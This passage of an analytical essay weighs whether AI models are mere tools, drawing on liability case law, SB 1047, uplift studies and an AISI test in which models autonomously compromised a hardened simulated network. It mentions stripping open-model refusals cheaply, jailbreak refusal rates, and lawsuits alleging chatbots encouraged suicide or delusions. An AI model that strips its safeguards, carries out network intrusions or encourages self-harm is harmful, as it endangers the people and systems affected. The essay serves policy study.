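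"Contributed substantially" resembles "materially enabled" in SB 1047. A model that supplies the expertise a poisoner lacks looks more like the power tools than the valves, which did nothing to release the asbestos. The comparison is imperfect because the tools had one hazardous use, while a general-purpose model has many harmless ones, and because *O'Neil* concerned other manufacturers' products, not crimes. Still, under *O'Neil*, California courts consider what a product contributed to the harm, as well as whether someone else's product or decision was involved.

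In *Ramos*, the same court considered a claim against suppliers of raw materials. Flavio Ramos had worked for decades in a metal foundry and developed a lung disease. He blamed fumes from the molten metal and dust from the plaster, sand and limestone used to make molds. The suppliers said they had only provided ingredients for somebody else's products. The court rejected this defense because Ramos alleged that the materials themselves, not a finished product, had hurt him while the foundry used them as the suppliers intended. The court did not find the suppliers liable, and Ramos still had to prove that the materials were defective or that the suppliers should have given better warnings.

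### Is a model a component?

A model sold to other companies fits the component-parts doctrine fairly well if the developer only supplies it. Suppose a software company builds an appointment assistant for a clinic on a standard model, connects it to the wrong database and sends patients one another's medical details. The model worked properly, and the software company made the mistake. The developer is much like the motor maker in *Lee*, and the doctrine gives Ng most of what he wanted.

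The doctrine gives less protection to a developer that sends engineers to help adapt the model and design the assistant, because that may be substantial participation. It also doesn't protect the developer if the model itself is defective. If the model invents dangerous drug doses in every medical product built with it, the flaw existed before any customer adapted it.

For SB 1047, the important question is whether weak safeguards against criminals can count as a defect. The doctrine leaves that question open, but its rationale is weaker here than it is for motors, because the model's developer is usually in a better position than the maker of the finished product to check whether the model could help criminals. The developer would have to study the appointment assistant to find out whether it mixes up patients, but can test whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent without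 knowing anything about the clinic. A small software company is unlikely to have anyone who can run that test, whereas Lasar, who had been designing machines since 1922, knew what he needed to know about motors.

The doctrine doesn't apply when a developer offers its own model directly to the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, because the chatbot is the finished product. *Ramos* can't settle whether the developer is liable if someone uses the chatbot to make a weapon. The foundry in that case was using its materials as the suppliers intended, whereas no developer intends its model to help poisoners. Victims would still need to show a defect or negligence to recover damages.

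California courts weigh several factors before recognizing a duty in negligence cases. Those listed in *O'Neil* include how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, how blameworthy that conduct was, whether a duty would prevent future harm, how much it would burden the defendant and the community, and whether insurance is available. Nearly all of these favored the valve and pump makers, who had sold their equipment more than 20 years before O'Neil came aboard and had no control over what the Navy bought afterward. They would be less favorable to a developer that runs its own chatbot and leaves out a cheap safeguard, although the developer could point out that a $500 billion disaster is hard to insure against.

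### The fertilizer cases

Among cases on ordinary goods, the closest to the misuse that SB 1047 was about came out of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. On February 26, terrorists set off a bomb in a garage under the building, killing six people. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the building, sued three companies that it said had made or sold the fertilizer in the bomb.

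The Port Authority alleged that the companies had ignored a cheap precaution. In 1968, an inventor had patented a way to stop ammonium nitrate fertilizer from exploding by mixing in 5 to 10 percent of another fertilizer, at little extra cost. One stated purpose of the process was to prevent bombings, and from 1985 any manufacturer could use it for free. Several European countries had restricted the sale of fertilizer that could explode, and the Port Authority said American manufacturers had resisted similar laws at home.

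In *Port Authority of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp.* (1999), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that a suit against fertilizer makers over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing could not go to trial. Even assuming that everything the Port Authority alleged was true, the court found that the companies had no duty to prevent the attack. The fertilizer was safe as fertilizer and became explosive only when the terrorists mixed it with other chemicals, and the companies had no control over it after selling it. The court held that manufacturers need not prevent criminal misuse that is "entirely foreign" to a product's purpose.

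The court added that the terrorists' actions were a *superseding cause*, a later act that the law treats as breaking the link between a maker's conduct and the harm. Nobody denied that the fertilizer helped cause the explosion in the everyday sense. But a superseding cause limits legal responsibility, and the court acknowledged that judges set such limits partly for reasons of fairness and policy.

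Foreseeability mattered to both conclusions under New Jersey law. Misuse does not automatically excuse a manufacturer in New Jersey or many other states. In California, for example, a product can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an "intended or reasonably foreseeable manner". A chair maker should expect people to stand on chairs, but a knife maker, in an example from a New Jersey case, does not have to plan for people who use the knife as a toothpick. The Third Circuit found that the bombing was not reasonably foreseeable either. It considered such an attack only a remote possibility, given one accidental explosion about 50 years earlier, one bombing in the United States almost 30 years earlier and scattered attacks abroad.

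Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing had already lost a similar case. The trial court in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc.* (1996) found that the fertilizer maker owed them no duty. The Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the result in 1998 because it considered the bombers a superseding cause. As the Third Circuit quotes the opinion, the defendants could not have foreseen that fertilizer sold to a Kansas cooperative would be used "to blow up the Murrah Building". Few crimes are foreseeable if a court describes them that precisely. The World Trade Center bombing had happened two years earlier, so a fertilizer company could at least have foreseen that terrorists might build another large bomb.

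Judge William Hoeveler agreed with the result in the Port Authority's case but warned that it rested on a "slender and temporal reed", the claim that the crime was unforeseeable. He thought experience and manufacturers' failure to use available safeguards might together eventually create new duties. A developer that releases a model after several similar attacks would therefore have a weaker defense than the first developer whose model someone misused.

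Hoeveler's warning applies less well to New York law, which the court considered separately. The court wrote that in New York the rule held even when misuse was foreseeable. In one case, a criminal had put cyanide in Tylenol capsules, and the victim's side argued that the manufacturer should have sold solid caplets, which are harder to tamper with. The manufacturer won, even though someone had poisoned the same product in the same way four years earlier. In another case, a customer had altered a machine's safety guard, and New York's highest court excused the manufacturer "however foreseeable that modification may have been".

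The safety guard case is probably the best precedent for developers of open-weight models. If a criminal downloads a model and fine-tunes away its refusals, the developer can argue that this is like removing the guard from a machine. The argument would be weaker in New Jersey, where the maker of an altered product can be liable if it should have foreseen the alteration and could have made it less dangerous. The argument also assumes that the guard was adequate to begin with. That is harder to show when a guard is easy to remove than when removing it takes special tools and hours of work, and stripping the safeguards from leading open models in 2024 cost an estimated $2.50 or less.

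The fertilizer cases are the strongest legal support for the tool argument. The courts did not hold the companies liable for mass murder, even though they had allegedly refused to take a cheap, known precaution. But the Third Circuit was deciding what judges should do when no statute applies, and it explicitly left any wider duty to the legislature. With SB 1047, a legislature tried to create such a duty. After the Oklahoma City bombing, Congress also considered regulating the product itself. An appendix to a later study, the National Academies' *An Analysis of the Legal Issues Attendant to the Marking, Inerting, or Regulation of Explosive Materials*, covers the legal problems of putting tracers in explosives, making chemicals inert and licensing their sale. So a court's refusal to hold fertilizer companies liable does little to support the argument that a legislature should not require AI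 developers to take precautions.

### The cockpit doors

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, injured people and the families of some who had died sued Boeing as the maker of the planes that crashed into the Pentagon and a field in Pennsylvania. They argued that Boeing should have designed cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. Much like the fertilizer companies, Boeing replied that it had no duty to stop people from using its planes as weapons and that the terrorists alone were the legal cause of the deaths.

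In *In Re September 11 Litigation* (2003), a federal trial court in New York let most of the claims against Boeing go forward. Judge Alvin Hellerstein found that hijackings were common enough for an aircraft manufacturer to foresee that intruders might take over a cockpit and crash a plane. Boeing did not have to foresee the exact plot. He also rejected the argument that the cockpit doors couldn't be defective because the hijackers were not their intended users. He reasoned that a locked door is meant to protect the people behind it, and that if a burglar's break-in counted as misuse, no maker of doors and locks could ever be liable.

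Hellerstein distinguished the fertilizer cases mainly on foreseeability in the claims against Boeing, but he emphasized control in the passenger-screening claims against the airlines and security companies. A fertilizer maker can't decide who buys its product or what they mix it with, but the airlines and their contractors decided who boarded and what they carried. The companies had a duty to screen passengers because of the risk of hijackings, so a hijacking could hardly be outside that duty.

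Under New York law, a later crime usually breaks the causal link between an earlier careless act and the harm, unless the crime was reasonably foreseeable. For someone to be liable for neglecting a precaution, the harm must also be of the kind the precaution exists to prevent. Hellerstein's opinion describes a case in which gas station attendants failed to make a customer turn off his engine, and the car slid backward into another man. The station was not liable, because people turn off their engines at a pump to prevent fires and explosions. It might have been liable if the fumes had caught fire.

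Hellerstein ruled before the parties had gathered evidence, when judges must assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true. He did not find that the doors were defective or that Boeing had been careless, and he dismissed the strict liability claims under Virginia law because Virginia doesn't recognize them in product cases. SDNY Blog's *Judge Hellerstein Rules United Not Liable for World Trade Center Tower 7 Collapse* describes a later ruling, in which he held that United Airlines owed no duty to the people suing over a third building, which debris from one of the twin towers had struck. He was wary of making a company pay without limit for what other people do.

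Trained refusals and account bans resemble cockpit doors more than fertilizer. They exist to prevent misuse, so a developer can't easily argue that an attack on them is unrelated to their purpose. A developer that runs its own model also resembles the airlines, because it can see requests and close accounts. An open-weight developer is more like a fertilizer company, because it gives up control when it publishes the weights. But it chooses whether to publish them, and it can test the model first. A developer's legal position depends more on how much it can foresee, which is a question of evidence, than on whether anyone calls a model a tool.

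None of these cases supports holding a maker liable for all misuse. The fertilizer makers were not liable, and the claims against Boeing depended on it having designed a door badly. A developer that had taken reasonable precautions could still have a good defense if a clever attacker stole its model.

### Steam boilers

Makers can face regulation as well as lawsuits, even when their product is a general-purpose technology. In the nineteenth century, steam boilers drove boats, sawmills, printing presses and textile factories. They also exploded often, and American lawmakers gradually came to regulate the boiler itself. Ng argued for a different approach, in which safety rules apply to applications such as blenders rather than to general-purpose technologies such as motors.

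*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), by the historian John Burke, covers the early part of this history. After a series of steamboat disasters, Congress passed a law in 1838 that required regular inspections of steamboat boilers. The law also treated an explosion by itself as evidence of negligence, so the boat's owner had to prove that nobody had been careless. That rule fell between ordinary negligence and strict liability. The inspections were lax and boilers kept exploding. In 1852 Congress set a maximum working pressure and had inspectors test boilers with water at a higher pressure than they would face in use.

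In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state soon adopted detailed rules for building and inspecting boilers. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote a national code, first published in 1915, which many states made compulsory. The rules for a boiler's shell and safety valve were the same whether the boiler powered a shoe factory or a brewery.

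Lawmakers could regulate boilers this way because a weak boiler can explode no matter what it powers. They also regulated how boilers were used, and the 1852 law required licenses for steamboat pilots and engineers. Boilers are a counterexample to the claim that safety rules can't sensibly apply to a general-purpose device. But this doesn't show that such rules make sense for AI models, because inspectors can find a weak boiler by testing it with water and a pressure gauge, without considering how a criminal might misuse the steam. The comparison would hold only if testers could find a model's dangers before knowing how people would use the model.

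The boiler rules, too, required makers to test their boilers and build them to code, but didn't make them liable for what customers did with the power.

### Chatbots as products

Courts have only begun to apply this law to AI, and most of the early cases concern harm to users rather than attacks on others. The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024. She alleged that the app's design had made him dependent on it and that the company had failed to protect children.

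One dispute was whether a chatbot is a product, since product liability law developed around physical things like hammers. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando ruled that Garcia could treat the app as a product where her claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She was deciding only whether the case could continue, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

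The judge also refused to dismiss Garcia's claim against Google as the maker of a component, so a court has already applied the motor rule to an AI model. Garcia alleged that Google had helped to develop the underlying model and integrate it into the app, which would bring Google within the exception for substantial participation. A developer that had only sold access to a standard model would have had a better argument.

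OpenAI has explicitly raised misuse as a defense. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that it had caused his death and attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It said that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that he had broken its terms of use, which prohibited minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone from bypassing its safeguards.

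Those kinds of use are not equally good defenses. Under California's test for defective design, a use can be unauthorized and unintended and still be reasonably foreseeable. Calling the use unforeseeable would help OpenAI most, but that is hard to reconcile with the company's terms, because a company that forbids people to evade its safeguards expects some of them to try. OpenAI has better arguments, such as that its safeguards were reasonable or that a different design would not have saved Adam Raine. Even if Raine was partly at fault, California law would generally reduce damages rather than rule them out.

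The tool argument is mainly about people who harm others, so lawsuits over violence fit it more closely. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusion that she was conspiring against him. In March 2026, the family of a girl wounded in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI in Canada. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account for violent content months before the attack but had not told the police, which the family claims it should have done.

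The Adams estate alleges that the chatbot itself contributed to the motive for the killing, which no hammer or motor could do. The Canadian suit is more like the airport screening claims, because it depends on what the company knew about one person and what it did with that knowledge. Few toolmakers learn anything about a customer's plans, which would weaken any argument by OpenAI that banning an account is about all a toolmaker can do.

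Tech Policy Press, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), reported that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. These allegations are not court findings. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

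The attorneys general also accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They could win on that claim even if the tool argument were correct, because the claim concerns what the company told the public. A hammer maker that advertises a brittle hammer as unbreakable has misled its customers, however they use it.

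## Whether danger lies in the model or in its use

Inspectors could test a steam boiler without knowing what it would power. If Ng was right that a model becomes safe or dangerous only in an application, nobody can test a model's safety without knowing its application, and SB 1047 would have had developers looking for danger in the model rather than in its applications.

### A phishing email is an ordinary email

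Ng took the idea from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, who set it out in March 2024 in the AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*. The essay is mostly about misuse, and its main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email with a link or attachment that steals the recipient's password or infects their computer.

Narayanan and Kapoor had found in small tests that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. As in Ball's example of the wastewater plant, nothing in the text of such an email shows that it is malicious. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. To ensure that a model never helped with phishing, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails.

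The general argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a model's output does harm usually depends on facts about how someone will use it.
2. An attacker can keep those facts from the model.
3. So the model can't tell the harmful request from the innocent one, and has to help with both or refuse both.
4. Refusing both would block too many good uses.
5. So most defenses against misuse have to be outside the model.

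This complaint differs from Ng's, which was about jailbreaks. Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers might eventually fix jailbreaks, but a model nobody could jailbreak would still write the email.

They gave two more examples. Much of what a would-be bioterrorist might ask is ordinary biology, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering. A model that never wrote a false sentence could still help a propagandist, who would ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context himself. They cited research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

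They proposed defending the places where attacks arrive. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, for example, stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

They allowed a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They first included sexual images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine who has consented. They still thought developers should block all nude images, because doing so has much smaller drawbacks than blocking all emails. This correction changes the argument considerably, because if a blanket refusal can be worthwhile even when the model lacks context, the fourth step depends on whether the benefits of refusing outweigh the drawbacks, and it could be true of emails without being true of other content.

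The essay also supports the hammer analogy less than its use in the SB 1047 debate suggested. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted model testing to continue, mainly to give early warning of what attackers would soon be able to do. Their example was a system that could automate a whole cyberattack, from researching the victim to hiding the traces. They wanted outsiders to run such tests, because a developer that tested too thoroughly might learn that its model was good at hacking and then have to admit releasing it anyway. They thought companies that host models should have to monitor and report misuse. They also wrote that developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of harmful uses, since they profit from the good ones, but Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no legal tool to enforce this.

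*AI as Normal Technology*, a longer essay published in April 2025, restates the argument. It argues that the main defenses against misuse belong downstream of the model, and it favors making society more resilient over restricting who can have powerful models.

### All models, or only some

Jeremy Nixon, who founded the San Francisco start-up hub AGI House, went further than Narayanan and Kapoor. He told TechCrunch in 2024 that probably all models had hazardous capabilities as SB 1047 defined them, and that it was a mistake for the bill to distinguish between models on this basis.

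Nixon was right that any model can play some part in a catastrophe, as can a telephone. But the April text applied only to capabilities that made a catastrophe significantly easier to cause, and losing access to a model that writes emails would barely hinder an attacker. Testers can find out whether models differ in how much they help with the difficult parts of an attack.

Nixon's claim and Midha's description of models as "neutral pieces of technology" both reflect an older philosophical thesis, that artifacts are value-neutral. On this view, the things people make are neither good nor bad in themselves, and values belong only to the people who make and use them. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the thesis in a 2014 essay whose title begins "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". He challenged his opponents to say where in an object its values are supposed to be. The political theorist Langdon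 Winner had argued against the thesis in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He wrote that some technologies favor particular arrangements of power no matter who has them. An atomic bomb, for example, requires a strict chain of command for as long as it exists.

Pitt may well be right that technology is value-neutral, but something value-neutral can still be dangerous. Arsenic has no values, yet a grocer who shelves it next to the sugar has done something wrong. Someone can accept that models are value-neutral and still want developers to test them, for the same reason we want grocers to read labels.

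### How much the setting matters

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply posted in May 2024, accepts many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejects their general rule. Some precautions work best in the model and others in the product or the place where people use it, so one has to look at each danger separately. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) write in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers already do both kinds of work. Downstream safety is the traditional kind, such as assessing a self-driving car against the roads and speeds it will meet. Upstream safety covers dangers that don't belong to any one application, such as a model that will explain how to make a bomb.

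Calling a model's capability dangerous can mean something similar to calling glass fragile. We call a pane fragile even when it is safely packed in a crate, because it would break in many of the settings where it is likely to end up. Once the public has access to a model, the likely settings include use by a few people who want to do serious harm. If the capability would let them succeed, the developer can know it is dangerous without knowing who they are.

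So the setting always matters, but it matters more for some capabilities than for others. The cost of refusing makes the difference clearer. Suppose that a fraction *m* of the people who make a certain kind of request mean harm. Refusing all of them prevents harm worth *H* for each malicious request and loses a benefit worth *B* for each honest one. Refusal is then worthwhile if

*mH* > (1 − *m*)*B*.

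For emails, *m* is tiny, and *H* is small because a crook can write an email without help. Almost everyone who asks is honest and would lose something if the model couldn't help. For a request that the model break into a company's network and seize control of it, doing all the work itself, *H* could be millions of dollars, and *m* is surely higher. Some of these requests are honest, because companies hire security testers to attack their own networks, and a model can't see the contract that gives the testers permission. But the profession is fairly small, so a developer can ask testers to prove who they are before it turns the capability on, which wouldn't be sensible for everyone who writes emails.

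### Model, search engine or expert

*H* depends on how much the model adds to what an attacker could do anyway. This is *uplift*, and measuring it requires a comparison. For a particular attacker and attack, let *p*₀ be the chance of success with a search engine and whatever else is already available, *p*₁ the chance with the model as well, and *p*₂ the chance with an expert's help instead of the model's. The uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀, or *p*₁/*p*₀ as a ratio. The fraction of the expert's help that the model replaces is

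(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (*p*₂ − *p*₀).

Suppose an amateur would succeed once in 1,000 attempts with a search engine, six times with a model and 21 times with an expert's help. The model makes success six times as likely as the search engine does, and provides a quarter of the improvement an expert would. A government weapons laboratory already has experts, so the same model might give it no uplift.

A large relative increase in the chance of success can add little danger. Tripling a one-in-a-billion chance leaves it negligible, but raising a 20 percent chance by one percentage point matters if many people try. The extra harm is roughly the increase in the chance of success, *p*₁ − *p*₀, multiplied by the number of people who will try and the damage each success would do.

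Narayanan and Kapoor wanted people to judge the release of a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing technology. In 2024 they reported that open-weight models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk from nonconsensual sexual images.

Narayanan and Kapoor measure a model's marginal risk against a baseline that includes existing models. If five companies have equally capable models, each can truthfully say that its own adds no risk, even if the five together have made an attack much easier. The April text of SB 1047 avoided this problem by using as its baseline how difficult the harm would be to cause without any covered model, so a developer couldn't cite its rivals' covered models as an excuse.

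### 153 novices in a laboratory

The bill's supporters worried most about biological weapons, and for a long time most of the evidence on this risk came from written tests. Narayanan and Kapoor criticized an OpenAI study that compared people using a model with people using only the internet, because it measured only how well they gathered information. Making a weapon also takes a laboratory, materials and skill.

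*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a direct test of laboratory skill in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. For eight weeks, the participants attended four-hour laboratory sessions and attempted tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked on a harmless virus and got no protocols or technical coaching. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

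The trial's main measure was whether someone completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, so the models gave no uplift on this measure.

But hardly anyone in either group succeeded, so the result is imprecise. The models could have cut the chance of success to a quarter of what it was, multiplied it by 2.6, or had any effect in between. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Although the trial is weak evidence that the models of mid-2025 made no difference, it is good evidence that they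 didn't turn novices into virologists.

Other measures suggest that the models made some difference. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that using a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In growing cells, 69 percent succeeded with a model and 55 percent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner.

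Narayanan and Kapoor had considered finding information an easy part of making a weapon and listed growing cells without killing them among the hard parts. In the trial, growing cells was much easier than expected, and the models helped most with that task. In DNA assembly, the information itself was a problem, because the models often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents. The essay's conclusion that information alone doesn't make a weapon still fits the results well. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

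The researchers warned against treating their figures as a worst case. Participants were beginners with four hours of training in how to use the models, and 40 percent of those with models never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. The models dated from mid-2025 and were well behind the best of December 2026. However, participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made the work harder.

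Tests done entirely on computers measure a narrower kind of uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience did longer coding tasks. Such tests can show whether a model makes up for missing knowledge, but not whether it helps people do laboratory work such as keeping cells alive.

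### A network with no planted way in

A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so a model that can do the computer work can carry out the attack. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published the most striking test of this so far, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

Zero Energy is a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no deliberate weakness for the model to find. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, it had separate systems for the company's offices, administrators and research, with encrypted or signed traffic between machines and automatic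 protection on them.

Each model started on an ordinary attacker's computer with network access but no passwords. AISI gave it a goal and no further guidance. The goal was to recover the scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research systems, which would give the model control of them.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

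The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Sol and Astra come from the same company and faced the same network, so Nixon was wrong that models don't differ in what they could do for an attacker. As recently as April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a much easier AISI test, an attack on a small, weakly defended company.

Very little of this depended on context in the way a phishing email does. The model itself did everything that would have made the attack harmful, so nothing like a malicious attachment was hidden from it. The one important fact it couldn't check was whether the network's owner had agreed to the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor had asked for early warning when models became able to automate a complex attack, and by December 2026 models were close to being able to do so.

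AISI's conditions still differed from a real attack in several ways, most of which made the model's job easier:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks.
- Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pretend to be inside the network, so they could skip the machines on its edge.
- One of Windows' protections for stored passwords was off, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates.

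Real networks also have old, forgotten machines and employees who click on links. Zero Energy had neither, which probably made it a harder target than many real networks. AISI thought that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person directing the model might have improved the results.

So the test is strong evidence that these models can take over a fairly well-protected network by themselves if nobody interferes. It doesn't measure uplift, because AISI didn't compare human attackers with and without the models. It also doesn't show how often criminals will get a model in that condition, whether a company's security staff would catch it within 15 hours, or how much damage would follow. Taking over one company's research computers also falls far short of the $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure that SB 1047 was about.

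A test by another company, Irregular, found a different limit. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, and that its use in attacks could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But the model had no success against fully hardened targets.

The software around a model matters too. In *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, Constantin (2026) reports that only Claude Mythos finished when the consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, but that a cheap piece of added software then closed the gap between the models. This is better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor than the phishing email, since it shows that part of an AI system's ability to attack lies outside the model. It doesn't help a developer who wants to skip testing, though. A successful test shows that the model has the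 ability, but after a failed one the tester still has to consider whether the model could succeed with better software.

### What safeguards and attackers do with the same ability

The public doesn't get GPT-6 Astra in the form AISI tested. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its own tests of jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, and OpenAI can monitor high-risk users over a longer stretch of their activity.

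These measures partly address the essay's argument that a model lacks context. A single request reveals little about the person making it, but the company that runs the model can look at the whole account. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same point, noting that misuse is much easier to recognize from hundreds of requests than from one. Their conclusion that defenses belong outside the model can still be right, but the developer has to provide some of those defenses, because other companies can scan email but can't review OpenAI's accounts.

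Attackers can also avoid the leading companies. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC said on November 24, 2026, that cyberattacks using AI had risen markedly since September. The agency attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. It added that the attackers were using known weaknesses and that their tools did not let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do.

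That harm is real, but the kind of uplift differs from the one in AISI's test. If a burglar who could already pick locks can now pick many more in a night, burglaries increase even though his skill hasn't. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly forecasts that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. SB 1047 would not have covered most of these attacks because it focused on catastrophes.

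### The PHP flaws

Finding a way into a computer takes the same ability as finding what needs fixing. AISI says it used leading models for two weeks to look for mistakes in its own research platform and found one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. A much larger example came in October 2026.

A 2024 security audit found a flaw deep in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70 percent of websites. The volunteers and staff who maintain PHP couldn't agree on a fix because every option risked breaking other software. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, so it didn't seem urgent, and work stalled. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that several teams examined PHP with AI tools during 2026. On August 11, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported that attackers could exploit two serious flaws,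 including the old one. OpenAI and two other firms found the same flaws in their own audits. The PHP Foundation then made a fix its top priority and released one on October 21.

In the last days, rumors spread, Calif published a video of the attack by mistake, and another company released the fix early, which gave attackers a chance to study it. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline while updating them. But Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged that the world had largely avoided a wave of mass hacking.

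*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that AI had found two PHP flaws before attackers did. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the fix came out. Both statements can be true, because the defenders had known about the flaws since August.

This is good evidence against treating every powerful capability as harmful on balance. If OpenAI and the others had lacked models that were good at finding flaws, the old PHP flaw might have remained until a criminal worked out how to use it. A law that kept such models from everyone would also have kept them from Calif.

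The episode is weaker evidence that developers need not test their models, because the good outcome depended on defenders having about ten weeks to prepare a fix before attackers knew what to look for. A carpenter gets the same use from a hammer whether or not a burglar already has one, but with a model that finds software flaws, it matters a great deal who gets it first. A developer can give defenders a head start only if it has tested the model and knows what the model can do.

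It is also uncertain whether defenders will usually win. In September, the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued that attacks would probably grow faster than automated defenses could handle, because attackers could use AI more freely than defenders (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). So far the evidence is mixed. By early November, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, and experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But a fix protects only the people who install it. Greig cites an estimate by the security firm Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never be fixed, and attackers can now read the fix to find the flaw in those systems.

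## Whether a model acts or is only used

The models that took over the AI Security Institute's simulated network were given only a goal and worked for hours without anyone directing them. No hammer or motor does this. Supporters of SB 1047 could therefore answer the tool argument by arguing that a model can act, whereas a hammer is only used.

This reply requires only that the model, rather than a person, determines some of the steps between a request and its result, even if the model isn't conscious and doesn't want anything. Models do this to very different degrees, and the degree affects who should be held responsible for the harm.

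### Degrees of agency

Suppose a man breaks his former employer's window with a hammer and steals a filing cabinet of customer records. The hammer only supplied force for a plan he already had. This is Hildenbrand's case, and hardly anyone would blame the hammer's manufacturer.

If a thief wants records on a server but doesn't know how to get in, a model might tell him. He still commits the theft, but he depends on what the model told him. A computer expert who taught him the same thing might share the blame, depending on what the expert could tell about him and whether the thief could easily have learned it elsewhere. SB 1047's phrase "materially enabled" covered this kind of help if the harm was grave enough.

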